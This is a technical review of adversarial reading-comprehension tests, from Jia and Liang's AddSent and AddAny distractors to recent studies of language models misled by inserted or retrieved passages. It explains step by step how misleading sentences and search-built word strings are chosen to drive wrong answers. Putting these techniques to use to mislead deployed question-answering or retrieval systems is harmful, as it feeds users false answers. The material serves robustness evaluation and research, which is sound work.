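# Adversarial Test Sets for Reading Comprehension: Choosing the Content, Vocabulary and Fluency of Inserted Sentences

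## Reading comprehension tests and inserted sentences

To test a computer model's reading comprehension, a tester gives it a passage and a question about the passage, then compares its answer with answers that people have given. In an adversarial version of the test, the tester also inserts a misleading sentence, called a *distractor*, into the passage and measures how far the model's score falls. The distractor does not change the correct answer.

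Researchers make such tests because high scores on ordinary questions may not show comprehension. A model can do well by picking up patterns that usually work, such as looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) inserted distractors to test whether the models of the day had learned much more than such patterns. Sixteen published models lost about half their score on average.

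Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) ran ELECTRA-base, a small model by current standards, on one of Jia and Liang's test sets. Its share of exactly correct answers fell from 85.46% on the ordinary test to 68.90%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that newer and larger language models, including reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), are also easily misled by distracting text in the prompt.

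### SQuAD, multiple choice, and how to score an answer

Jia and Liang took their passages from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". The model has to choose among all the spans in the passage, without a list of options.

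*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct. The options can use words that are not in the passage, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him that she cannot afford the postage. Asked why she returned it, a careless reader will pick the option that she had no money. Her fiancé had put signs on the envelope, so the correct option is that she already knew what the letter would tell her. Exam writers also call an incorrect option a "distractor", but here it is called a *wrong option*, and "distractor" always means inserted text.

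Span answers need a more forgiving score, because two people can mark slightly different spans and both be right. SQuAD has two measures. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer):

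$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a typical disagreement between two human answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the model gives the short answer and the reference is the long one. The official scoring script (Hugging Face hosts a copy) first lowercases both and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves two words in the model's answer, both of which appear among the four left in the reference. Precision is therefore 2/2, recall is 2/4, F1 is 0.67 and EM is 0. Where a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best score on each measure, so a second reference reading "monsoon trough" would raise both F1 and EM to 1. Differences like this explain most of the gap between the two human scores on SQuAD, 77.0% EM and 86.8%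 F1.

Neither EM nor F1 suits a chatbot. If the reference answer is "gravity" and the model replies "Precipitation falls because of gravity", the reply is right but gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.33, because only one of its five words matches. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) therefore scored conversational models by *inclusion match*, which counts a reply as correct if it contains any of the reference answers. The weakness of this measure in adversarial tests is that a reply passes even if it also gives the distractor's answer.

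### One added sentence

Jia and Liang's best-known example starts from a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. According to the paragraph, Peyton Manning is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The model correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

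The added sentence is irrelevant to the question. It concerns a different (and non-existent) competition, a different number, and a jersey rather than an age. But it resembles a sentence that would answer the question, because it has a quarterback's name, a number close to 38, and a Bowl with a Roman numeral. "Jeff Dean" is the *fake answer*, a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one.

The model was an ensemble (several trained copies whose outputs are combined) of BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. BiDAF builds a representation of the passage that depends on the question. Match-LSTM, from Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, goes through the passage word by word, computes how strongly each word matches each word of the question, and then picks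 the words of the answer. BERT came later and trains on a large body of general text before it trains on the questions. *BERT* (2018) reports 90.9% F1 on SQuAD for a single large model. By then, models had little room to improve on the ordinary test. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on version 1.1 of SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human mark of 91.22 in September 2018.

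### Adversarial accuracy and its two requirements

To turn single examples into a score, Jia and Liang begin with the ordinary average. Write *p* for the passage, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer, *f* for the model and *D* for the set of test examples. The function *v* gives the F1 between the model's answer and the correct one. Standard accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v((p,q,a), f)$$

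An adversary *A* is a function that takes an example, and if it needs to the model as well, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v(A(p,q,a,f), f)$$

"Accuracy" here means the average F1 score, for both quantities. On the Super Bowl question, *v* falls from 1 to 0 because "Jeff Dean" and "John Elway" share no words. Over 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD questions, the BiDAF ensemble scored 80.0 on the original passages and 34.2 with AddSent, Jia and Liang's main procedure for writing grammatical distractors. The difference of 45.8 points is the *attack strength* of AddSent against that model under those conditions.

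Because *A* takes the model *f* as an input, the adversary may choose a different sentence for each model, so two models with the same adversarial accuracy may have been tested on different passages. Another measure is attack success rate, which *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples. Taken literally, this definition counts questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the rate is hard to interpret without the model's score on the original passages.

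Jia and Liang require each altered example to be *valid* and "close" to the original. An example is valid if a person reading the altered passage would still judge the stated answer to be correct. Without this requirement, a falling score might only mean that the model had correctly read a passage whose meaning had changed. Closeness has a precise meaning for images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that limit the numerical distance between the original and altered pictures to a small value. Jia and Liang have no such measure for text, and any reader can see the inserted sentence. Their examples are close only in the weaker sense that they keep every word of the original passage in the same order.

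### Overstability

The best-known attacks on image classifiers exploit *oversensitivity*, in which a model's output changes even though the meaning of the input has not. Xu and colleagues reproduce a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Text models can fail the same way. In another of their examples, changing one letter of the word "mood" in a news sentence about Soweto changed a classifier's topic label from world news to science and technology.

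Distractors exploit the opposite weakness, which Jia and Liang call *overstability*. An overstable model does not respond to small changes in wording that change the meaning. They contrast "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The two sentences state different facts but share most of their words, so a model that relies on shared words will treat either as an answer to a question about Tesla in 1880.

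The term can be confusing, because the model's answer in the Super Bowl example changes when it should not. The stability is in how the model judges a single sentence, which it still takes to be about the question after "Super" is changed to "Champ" and 38 to 37.

A model trained on SQuAD has many chances to learn this habit. Lai and colleagues cite an annotation of 1,000 SQuAD questions in which 39.8% exactly matched the wording of a span in the passage, compared with 15.8% in their own sample from RACE. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, relying partly on words shared between the question and the sentence, picked the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time.

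The failures fit this explanation. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models answered correctly before the insertion and incorrectly after it, and in 96.6% of these the wrong answer came from the added sentence. The BiDAF ensemble failed more often on long questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those it still answered correctly after the insertion and 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and one change leaves many matching words in a long question but perhaps hardly any in a short one. The ensemble also failed less often when the original passage contained a phrase from the question word for word, which gave the true answer sentence more overlap with the question. These are correlations in models from 2017, and long questions may be harder for other reasons.

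### Why add a sentence at all?

The direct counterpart of adding faint noise to a picture would be to reword the passage without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. But paraphrasing programs are unreliable, and most edits to a sentence alter its meaning, so someone would have to check each reworded passage before anyone could trust the score.

Adding a sentence avoids most of this. The altered example is (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*), where *s* is the new sentence and the question and answer are unchanged. The example is valid if *s* does not contradict the correct answer, and a distractor that meets this condition is called *compatible*. People still have to do some of the compatibility checking, but checking one sentence is far less work than checking a rewritten paragraph. The test is narrower, however, since high adversarial accuracy on inserted sentences is no evidence that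 a model can handle typing errors or rewording.

It also does not estimate everyday reliability. Wu and colleagues tested models on changes made by ordinary Wikipedia editors, who are not trying to mislead anyone. They replaced passages with later versions of the same paragraphs and kept only the questions whose reference answers still occurred in the text. Sixteen models of the BERT family lost at most 3.06% of their F1, with the largest losses on answerable questions. These models are stronger than the ones from 2017, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a loss of 3% is far smaller than a loss of half.

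### What the attacker can see

How much a distractor lowers a model's score depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts text attacks into four levels of access to the model. The table lists each level with the matching procedure from Jia and Liang, where one exists, and the BiDAF ensemble's F1 under that procedure. The ensemble's F1 on the unaltered passages was 80.0.

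| Access | What the attacker uses | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing from the model | AddOneSent: one grammatical sentence, picked at random | 46.9 |
| Answers only | The model's final answer | AddSent: the most damaging of several grammatical sentences | 34.2 |
| Probabilities | The probability of each possible answer | AddAny: a string of words found by search, grammatical or not | 2.7 |
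| Gradients | The model's internals, from which to compute how a small change of input changes the output | The panda picture | – |

Only the comparison between AddOneSent and AddSent isolates the effect of access to the model. Both draw on the same sentences, but AddSent also uses the model's answers to choose among them, which lowers the score by a further 12.7 points. The drop from AddSent to AddAny is much larger, but it combines the effects of two changes, because AddAny uses the model's probabilities and its inserted text doesn't have to be grammatical.

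Swapping one word in a distractor usually does not change the model's final answer, so an attacker who sees only answers cannot tell a promising swap from a useless one. The swap may still slightly lower the probability of the correct answer, and an attacker who sees probabilities can use these small drops to guide a search. Gradients would show in which direction to move, but Xu and colleagues point out that the methods for images do not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

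Attacks with more access to the model also require more computation. AddSent tries at most five sentences per question, while AddAny can query the model thousands of times per question, so Jia and Liang tested on a sample of 1,000 questions.

### The designer's choices

The designer of such a test set has to decide what the distractor is about. The Super Bowl sentence, for example, keeps the topic of the question, changes its particulars and supplies a fake answer of the right type. The designer also chooses the *word pool*, the set of words from which the distractor may be built. AddAny may use common words and any word of the question, while a variant, AddCommon, may use only common words. The designer can then select a sentence at random or keep whichever one lowers a given model's score most. The last choice is whether the distractor must be grammatical. Without that requirement, a search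 has far more strings to choose from, though most of them will be gibberish that no one would expect to meet in a real document.

Jia and Liang put their distractor sentences at the end of the passage, a choice they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". A distractor at the beginning would be where readers expect a topic sentence. One in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and so change what the original passage means.

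## What the inserted sentence says

Jia and Liang's AddSent procedure builds its distractor from the question rather than the passage. It alters the question, makes up an answer to the altered version, and combines the two into a statement. The distractor therefore repeats most of the original question's words but answers only the altered version.

### The four steps of AddSent

Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

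First, a program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". Names and numbers rarely have opposites, so for these the program uses GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers (here 100) and gives similar lists to words with similar uses. It picks the word with the most similar list and the same part of speech, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". The altered question is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"

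These changes are meant to make the distractor compatible with the passage, because a statement about NBC's foreign business cannot contradict a fact about ABC's domestic business. A random replacement for "ABC" would usually achieve that too, but a nearby word keeps the sentence on topic. If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the passage as it was, so the adversarial score can include questions with no distractor.

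The second step supplies the fake answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer, mostly the categories that standard language software assigns to words and names, and chose one fake answer for each type by hand. If the software labels the correct answer as a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean". The software recognised the correct answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

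In the third step, one of about 50 handwritten rules turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rule for this example rewrites a question of the form "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" as "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]", which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

The rules often produce clumsy or ungrammatical sentences, so in the fourth step five crowdworkers each correct the raw sentence. Three others then remove versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. AddSent runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

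Average F1 across sixteen models published by 2017 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang developed the attack using only four of these models. The other twelve fell from about 75 to 38 on average, so the attack did not depend only on peculiarities of those four.

The attack also changed the order of the models. An ensemble of ReasoNet models had the highest ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4 under attack. Two versions of Mnemonic Reader had slightly lower ordinary scores, 79.1 and 78.5, but did best under attack, with 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suspect, but did not test, that Mnemonic Reader benefits from a component that relates distant parts of the passage, which may help it collect more evidence for the correct answer.

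### Names, numbers and opposites

An AddSent distractor can differ from the question in a name, in a number or date, or in a word replaced by its opposite. Jia and Liang read 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble to see which changes were involved when the attack worked. They found a changed name in 75 of the distractors, an opposite in 33, a changed number or date in 17, and some other change introduced by a crowdworker in 7. The counts total more than 100 because one sentence can contain several changes, as the ABC example does.

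It would be easy to conclude that changing a name is the most effective way to mislead the model. But Jia and Liang counted only failures, and the strength of a type of change *t* depends on how often it succeeds when it is tried:

$$\text{failure rate for } t = \frac{\text{failures whose distractor contains change } t}{\text{all distractors that contain change } t}$$

A changed name appeared in 75 of the 100 failures, but the share of all AddSent distractors that contained one is missing. If that share was also 75%, the result is what one would expect if changing a name made no difference to the model. The true share is probably high, because questions about Wikipedia articles are full of names and AddSent looks for names to change. Some distractors also contain more than one kind of change. When a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution misleads a model, that one failure doesn't show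 whether "NBC" or "foreign" was responsible.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, come closer to a fair comparison. Their automatic attack uses synonyms to reword the sentence that contains the answer, and adds a distractor at the end of the passage. The distractor is a copy of the original answer sentence with different names and nouns and a fake answer. For example, "Tesla investigated..." can become "Charlie investigated...".

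BERT's EM on SQuAD fell from 80.9 to 40.1 under the full attack. It was 40.8 when the program replaced only names in the distractor and 44.0 when it replaced only other nouns. Replacing names alone therefore lowered EM nearly as much as replacing both. The difference between 40.8 and 44.0 is small, though, and the questions were not all the same, since the program produced 8,822 usable examples with names and 7,426 with nouns.

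### Distractors made from the answer sentence

A distractor can also mislead a model without supplying a wrong answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, distinguish text that appears to contain the answer from misleading context that draws the model towards a wrong answer elsewhere.

The AddAnsCtx test set (short for "answer context") uses the answer sentence with the answer removed as its distractor, so that the distractor provides only context. In one passage, the sentence "Air did not play a role in phlogiston theory..." answers a question about what the theory left out. AddAnsCtx deletes "Air" and adds the rest of the sentence to the end of the passage. BERT answered "Air" before the insertion and "buoyancy" after it. "Buoyancy" comes from a later sentence of the original passage and does not occur in the distractor.

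Liu and colleagues also made AddNegAns, which changes the answer sentence to contain a fake answer and then negates the sentence. For example, "I like this book" becomes "I do not like this movie".

The table gives F1 scores for four models on the ordinary test and with each kind of distractor added. QANet was designed for reading comprehension, while ERNIE 2.0, like BERT, is first trained on general text.

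| Model | No distractor | AddSent | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | 83.3 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| BERT (base) | 88.4 | 49.9 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT (large) | 90.6 | 60.2 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 92.5 | 64.8 | 86.8 | 89.1 |

AddSent lowers scores far more than the other two, partly because it tries several sentences and keeps the one that the model handles worst. This selection accounted for 12.7 points against the BiDAF ensemble. AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns each use a fixed rule without querying the model. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the gap between AddSent and AddAnsCtx, which is at least 20.9 points for every model in the table. The test sets also differ in size, from 1,000 questions for AddSent to 10,000 for AddAnsCtx.

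Whether AddAnsCtx or AddNegAns is harder depends on the model tested. Both sizes of BERT do worse with the negated fake answer, while QANet and ERNIE 2.0 do worse with the incomplete answer sentence.

### Why words from the question work

AddSent relies on the assumption that a model looks for a sentence with the same words as the question. Cao and colleagues tested this assumption without a distractor, by deleting words from the sentence that contains the answer. They sorted the words that this sentence shares with the question into names, other content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) and function words (such as "the" and "in"). For each group, they ran one test in which they removed the group from the answer sentence and another in which they kept only that group and the answer.

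One example question asks which city the Moscone Center is in. According to the answer sentence, the NFL Experience took place every year at the Moscone Center "located in San Francisco". Keeping only names reduces this sentence to "Moscone Center San Francisco", while keeping only content words leaves "Was located San Francisco". The table shows how BERT's EM changed from its starting value of 80.9.

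| Words shared with the question | Removed | Only these kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names | −5.4 | −23.4 |
| Content words | −18.6 | −5.3 |
| Function words | −5.2 | −24.1 |

Content words mattered most in both tests. When Cao and colleagues also shuffled the content words they had kept, EM rose to 4.1 points above the score on the original text instead of falling further, and BiDAF's rose by 10.7. Both models could find the answer in a scrambled list of words.

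The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Cao and colleagues tried several random orders and reported the best results, which favours a high score. Keeping only a few words also removes other phrases the model might have chosen by mistake, such as "NFL Experience". Deleting the rest of the passage and keeping the whole answer sentence raised BERT's EM by 2.8. The loss of 18.6 points does not have these problems, but some of that loss may be reasonable, since a sentence without its verb or main noun may no longer answer the question.

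The small effect of names helps to explain why AddSent's changes work. BERT lost only 5.4 points when the answer sentence no longer contained the names in the question. If its performance depends so little on the right name, a sentence with the wrong name can still be a good match for the model. The altered ABC question has a new name and one reversed adjective, but it keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution".

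The same reasoning could also explain why the BiDAF ensemble does better on short questions. "What causes precipitation to fall?" has three content words, so a distractor that changes one of them shares only two with the question.

The ensemble also did better when the passage repeated a phrase from the question. Jia and Liang found that the passage contained four consecutive words from the question for 41.5% of the questions the ensemble still answered correctly, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. If these links are causal, a designer could make a test set harder by selecting long questions that the passage answers in different words, without changing the distractors.

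### What the fake answer adds

To measure the effect of the fake answer, Cao and colleagues ran their attack again with the correct answer left in the distractor, but still changed its names and other nouns. On the same 9,559 examples, BERT's EM was 40.1 with a fake answer and 57.6 without one. Both figures are for the full attack, which also rewords the answer sentence.

Some of the 17.6-point difference comes from the scoring. EM compares the model's answer with the reference text and ignores where in the passage the model found it. If the added sentence places some other building in San Francisco, a model that takes "San Francisco" from this sentence has been misled but still gets full marks. Leaving out the fake answer therefore hides some of the model's mistakes and may prevent others, and EM cannot separate the two effects.

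Cao and colleagues also ran the attack with the reworded answer sentence but no distractor. BERT's EM was 54.1, slightly lower than the 57.6 it scored when they added a distractor containing the correct answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the run without a distractor produced only 5,646 examples. Still, a distractor that contains the correct answer does not seem to lower the score measurably, and it may even help by giving the model a second place to find the answer.

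Cao and colleagues compared BERT's answers on attacked SQuAD questions with the fake answers in the inserted sentences and found an F1 of 39.2. The attack lowered BERT's F1 against the correct answers by a similar amount, 37.4 points, which suggests that BERT usually gave the fake answer when the attack made it answer wrongly.

An inserted sentence can mislead a model without containing a fake answer. AddAnsCtx has none, yet it lowered the F1 of the base version of BERT by 14 points. One of the crowdworkers' sentences in Jia and Liang's test set also offers no answer. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

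Some wrong answers begin in the original passage and end in the distractor. This can happen because BiDAF predicts the first and last words of its answer separately, and the distractor may affect only the second prediction. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the SQuAD development set.

### Content types on later language models

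Sharing words with the question no longer seems to be enough for inserted text to mislead a model. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three language models on questions that require two facts from different paragraphs. They first used AddDoc, a 2019 attack that adds paragraphs worded like the question and had been very effective against models trained specifically on such questions. AddDoc did not lower the F1 score of any of the three: Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral stayed at 58.0.

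Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote distractors that offer a complete but wrong line of reasoning. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is Spy Hunter, and the answer is Adam Dawes. One fake paragraph describes Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game from Atari, and another names Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake. Only the developer doesn't match the question, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". Distractors of this kind lowered F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B.

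To test whether the whole line of reasoning mattered, Bhuiya and colleagues also inserted only paragraphs that imitate its last step, where the answer appears. These paragraphs resemble the question and the true answer sentence more closely. GPT-3.5 then lost 16.1 points instead of 24.4, and the other language models they tested also lost less. Longformer, an older type of model that they trained on the same kind of question, lost more (23.7 points instead of 19.9). One would expect this result if Longformer matched words and the language models followed the reasoning.

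Bhuiya and colleagues also compared distractors with changed names to distractors with other changed details. The difference was significant only for Llama-2-13B, which did worse with changed names. Even this result is uncertain, because the published numbers are not quite consistent. According to the text, 547 examples had changed names and 132 had other changes, but the overall averages imply that about 85% of the examples belong to the column for other changes. The labels may have been swapped in either the text or the table.

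Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, compared four kinds of content on the same questions. They were interested in systems that search a collection of documents and put the results into a language model's prompt, so their distractors are short passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one passage of each kind for every question:

- **Related topic:** the passage stays close to the subject but does not answer the question. Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives the birth date of his son.
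- **Hypothetical:** the passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different.
- **Negation:** the passage gives a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
- **Modal statement:** the passage gives a wrong answer as a mere possibility, as in "The Pyramids may have been built via...".

They gave each model the question and one misleading passage, without the correct passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The *distracting effect* of a passage is the probability that the model fails to do so:

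$$DE = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE})$$

Across seven Llama, Falcon and Qwen models, related-topic passages were generally the weakest of the four kinds and modal statements were the strongest on average. For example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again"; the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The model answered correctly when the prompt also contained a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films. When the prompt instead contained a passage about a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model gave that title. Both passages name films, but only the second connects a film to the song in the question. Amiraz and colleagues class the second passage as a modal statement, but the categories overlap, and it could just as well be a negation because it states that the belief is incorrect.

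They then added misleading passages to prompts that contained the correct passage. Misleading passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, they lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2%, while passages with an effect below 0.2 lowered it only to 80.1%. This confirms that the measure predicts real errors. But Amiraz and colleagues grouped these passages by strength and not by kind, so the ranking of the four kinds comes from prompts that lacked the correct passage.

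Whether the distractor is true also makes a difference. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a test in which a model completes "Greece is located in" after reading either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa". Both sentences made the model more likely to name the continent it had just read, but the false one had a much larger effect. The test measured changes in the model's scores for the next word, which may be too small to change its answer. If the result carries over to whole passages, it may make AddSent more effective, because AddSent's sentences are typically false or about things that do not exist.

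The comparison closest to the old changed-name distractor is from Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They gave models 300 short records, one of which contained the answer, and varied the other records while keeping the prompt length roughly constant. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated text or covered a different attribute of the same subject. When the other records had the same format as the correct one but concerned a different person or thing, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 96.7% for GPT-4.1.

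Names that resembled the correct one did less harm. With records about people who shared the correct person's surname, Claude Sonnet 4 was back at 100% and GPT-4.1 at 98.3%. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name was still enough to tell the records apart, but they did not test this. The samples were small, and the only statistically significant difference in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2).

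## Which words the inserted sentence may use

In AddSent, the distractor is an altered copy of the question, so the choice of content largely determines the vocabulary. For AddAny, Jia and Liang instead specified a pool of words and had a program search for the ten-word string that most damaged the model's answer, whether or not the string meant anything. A designer can learn which words cause the damage by running the same search with different pools.

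### The AddAny search

The search works as follows:

1. Fill ten positions with random common words. Jia and Liang took these from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English.
2. Go through the positions in random order. For each one, collect a set of candidates: 20 newly drawn common words and every word of the question.
3. Try each candidate in that position while the other nine words stay the same. Each time, add the whole string to the end of the passage and get the model's probability for every possible answer.
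4. Keep the candidate with the lowest expected F1 and move to the next position. One pass covers all ten positions.
5. Stop as soon as the model's most probable answer has an F1 of 0. If this hasn't happened after three passes, start four more random strings and run up to three further passes on all five.

The expected F1 of a string *s* weights the F1 of each possible answer *b* by the probability that the model gives it:

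$$\text{expected F1}(s) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid p+s,\, q) \times F1(b, a)$$

One of Jia and Liang's questions is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", with the answer "Prague". Suppose the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.9 and "Gospić", the town he left, a probability of 0.1, so the expected F1 is 0.9. If putting "city" in the fourth position changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the expected F1 falls to 0.8. The model still answers "Prague", but if no other candidate lowers the expected F1 further, the search keeps "city" and continues from there.

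Common words alone can form 10³⁰ different ten-word strings, so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. Because it changes one word at a time, it can also get stuck on a string that no single change would improve. The four extra strings give it new starting points.

The cost depends on the length of the question. If a question has ten distinct words and none of them is among the common words drawn, each position has 30 candidates. One pass over one string therefore takes 10 × 30 = 300 queries to the model. The longest possible search runs three passes on one string and three on five:

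$$3 \times 300 + 3 \times 5 \times 300 = 5{,}400$$

Each further distinct word in the question can add as many as 180 queries. For 1,000 questions of this length, the maximum would be 5.4 million queries, compared with 5,000 for AddSent. The actual number is lower because the search stops when it succeeds.

### Common words and question words

AddAny lowered the average F1 of Jia and Liang's four main models from 75.7 to 6.7. AddCommon, which leaves the question's words out of the pool, lowered it to 46.1.

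| Model | No distractor | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

A string of common words can therefore lower a model's score by about 30 points without imitating the question. The same four models averaged 43.4 on AddOneSent, which inserts a single sentence that resembles the question and requires no queries to the model. Common words chosen through thousands of queries lowered scores by roughly as much.

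Putting the question words into the pool lowered the average by a further 39.4 points. Some of this drop may come from the search having more candidates to try, about 30 per position instead of 20. However, AddCommon can still use some words from the question, because "what", "did" and "in" are common words. Each draw offers 20 of the 1,000 common words, so a given word has about a 45% chance of appearing at least once in the 30 draws of the first three passes. AddCommon mainly lacks the question's rarer words, such as "Tesla" or "quarterback".

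When the inserted sentence used only common words, the ensembles outscored the single models by 12.1 points for Match-LSTM and 10.9 for BiDAF. Under AddAny, the Match-LSTM ensemble led by only 4.1 points, and the BiDAF ensemble did slightly worse than the single model. This may be because the copies in an ensemble react differently to irrelevant words but all rely on matching words from the question, which the search could exploit in all of them at once.

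Some question words affect an attack's success more than others. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analyses 1,000 AddSent distractors used against a reading comprehension model of that year. It measures each question word's *attribution*, which is how much the word contributed to the model's answer. The attack failed in 63% of cases where the distractor lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution, and in 40% of the others. Restoring such a noun made the attack work in a few of the failed cases. AddSent may replace an influential word by accident, whereas AddAny can use any question word and find the influential ones by trial.

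### Adding words from the wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, the inserted sentence can also use words from the wrong options. *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest test of *vocabulary extension*, in which the designer enlarges the word pool step by step. The paper uses MovieQA, a set of film questions that each have five options. The model reads a plot summary from Wikipedia and picks an option.

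Blohm and colleagues compared convolutional and recurrent models. The convolutional models detect patterns in runs of up to five words, wherever these occur. The recurrent models process the words in order and carry information forward from each word to the next. Blohm and colleagues trained eleven models of each kind from different random starting values and kept the nine that did best on the validation questions.

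The attack adapts AddAny to multiple choice. It starts with ten common words, changes them one at a time to lower the model's confidence in the correct option, and adds the string to the end of the plot. Because the search was slow, Blohm and colleagues ran only two passes, on 200 random questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine models of each kind, where guessing would score 20%.

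| Pool | Candidates for each position | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | – | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| AddC | 20 common words | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AddQ | 10 common words and all question words | 57.4% | 68.1% |
| AddQA | The AddQ pool and all words from wrong options | 13.6% | 23.2% |

Common words made little difference. The recurrent models lost 1.2 points, or about two questions in 200. With question words, the convolutional models lost a further 16.0 points and the recurrent models a further 11.9. Words from the wrong options had by far the largest effect, with further losses of 43.8 points for the convolutional models and 44.8 for the recurrent ones.

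One question asks what Aziz does after he moves to Kashmir. The correct option is that he opens a clinic, and a wrong option is that he opens a clothing store. The search produced the string "what aziz what do do what clothing opens do do", and a convolutional model chose the clothing store. Every word in the string occurs in the question or in a wrong option. "Opens" also occurs in the correct option. AddQA doesn't draw words from that option, but it can use words that also occur in a wrong one.

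The convolutional models' score of 13.6% is below chance, but this does not prove that the strings drew them towards particular wrong options. Even if the added words changed a model's answers erratically, a search that tries hundreds of strings would often find one that produces a wrong answer.

The recurrent models did better with every pool. Their lead grew from 4.2 points without a distractor to 10.7 with AddQ and 9.6 with AddQA. Blohm and colleagues conclude that recurrent models depend less on matching patterns. Even with this lead, the recurrent models were close to chance with AddQA.

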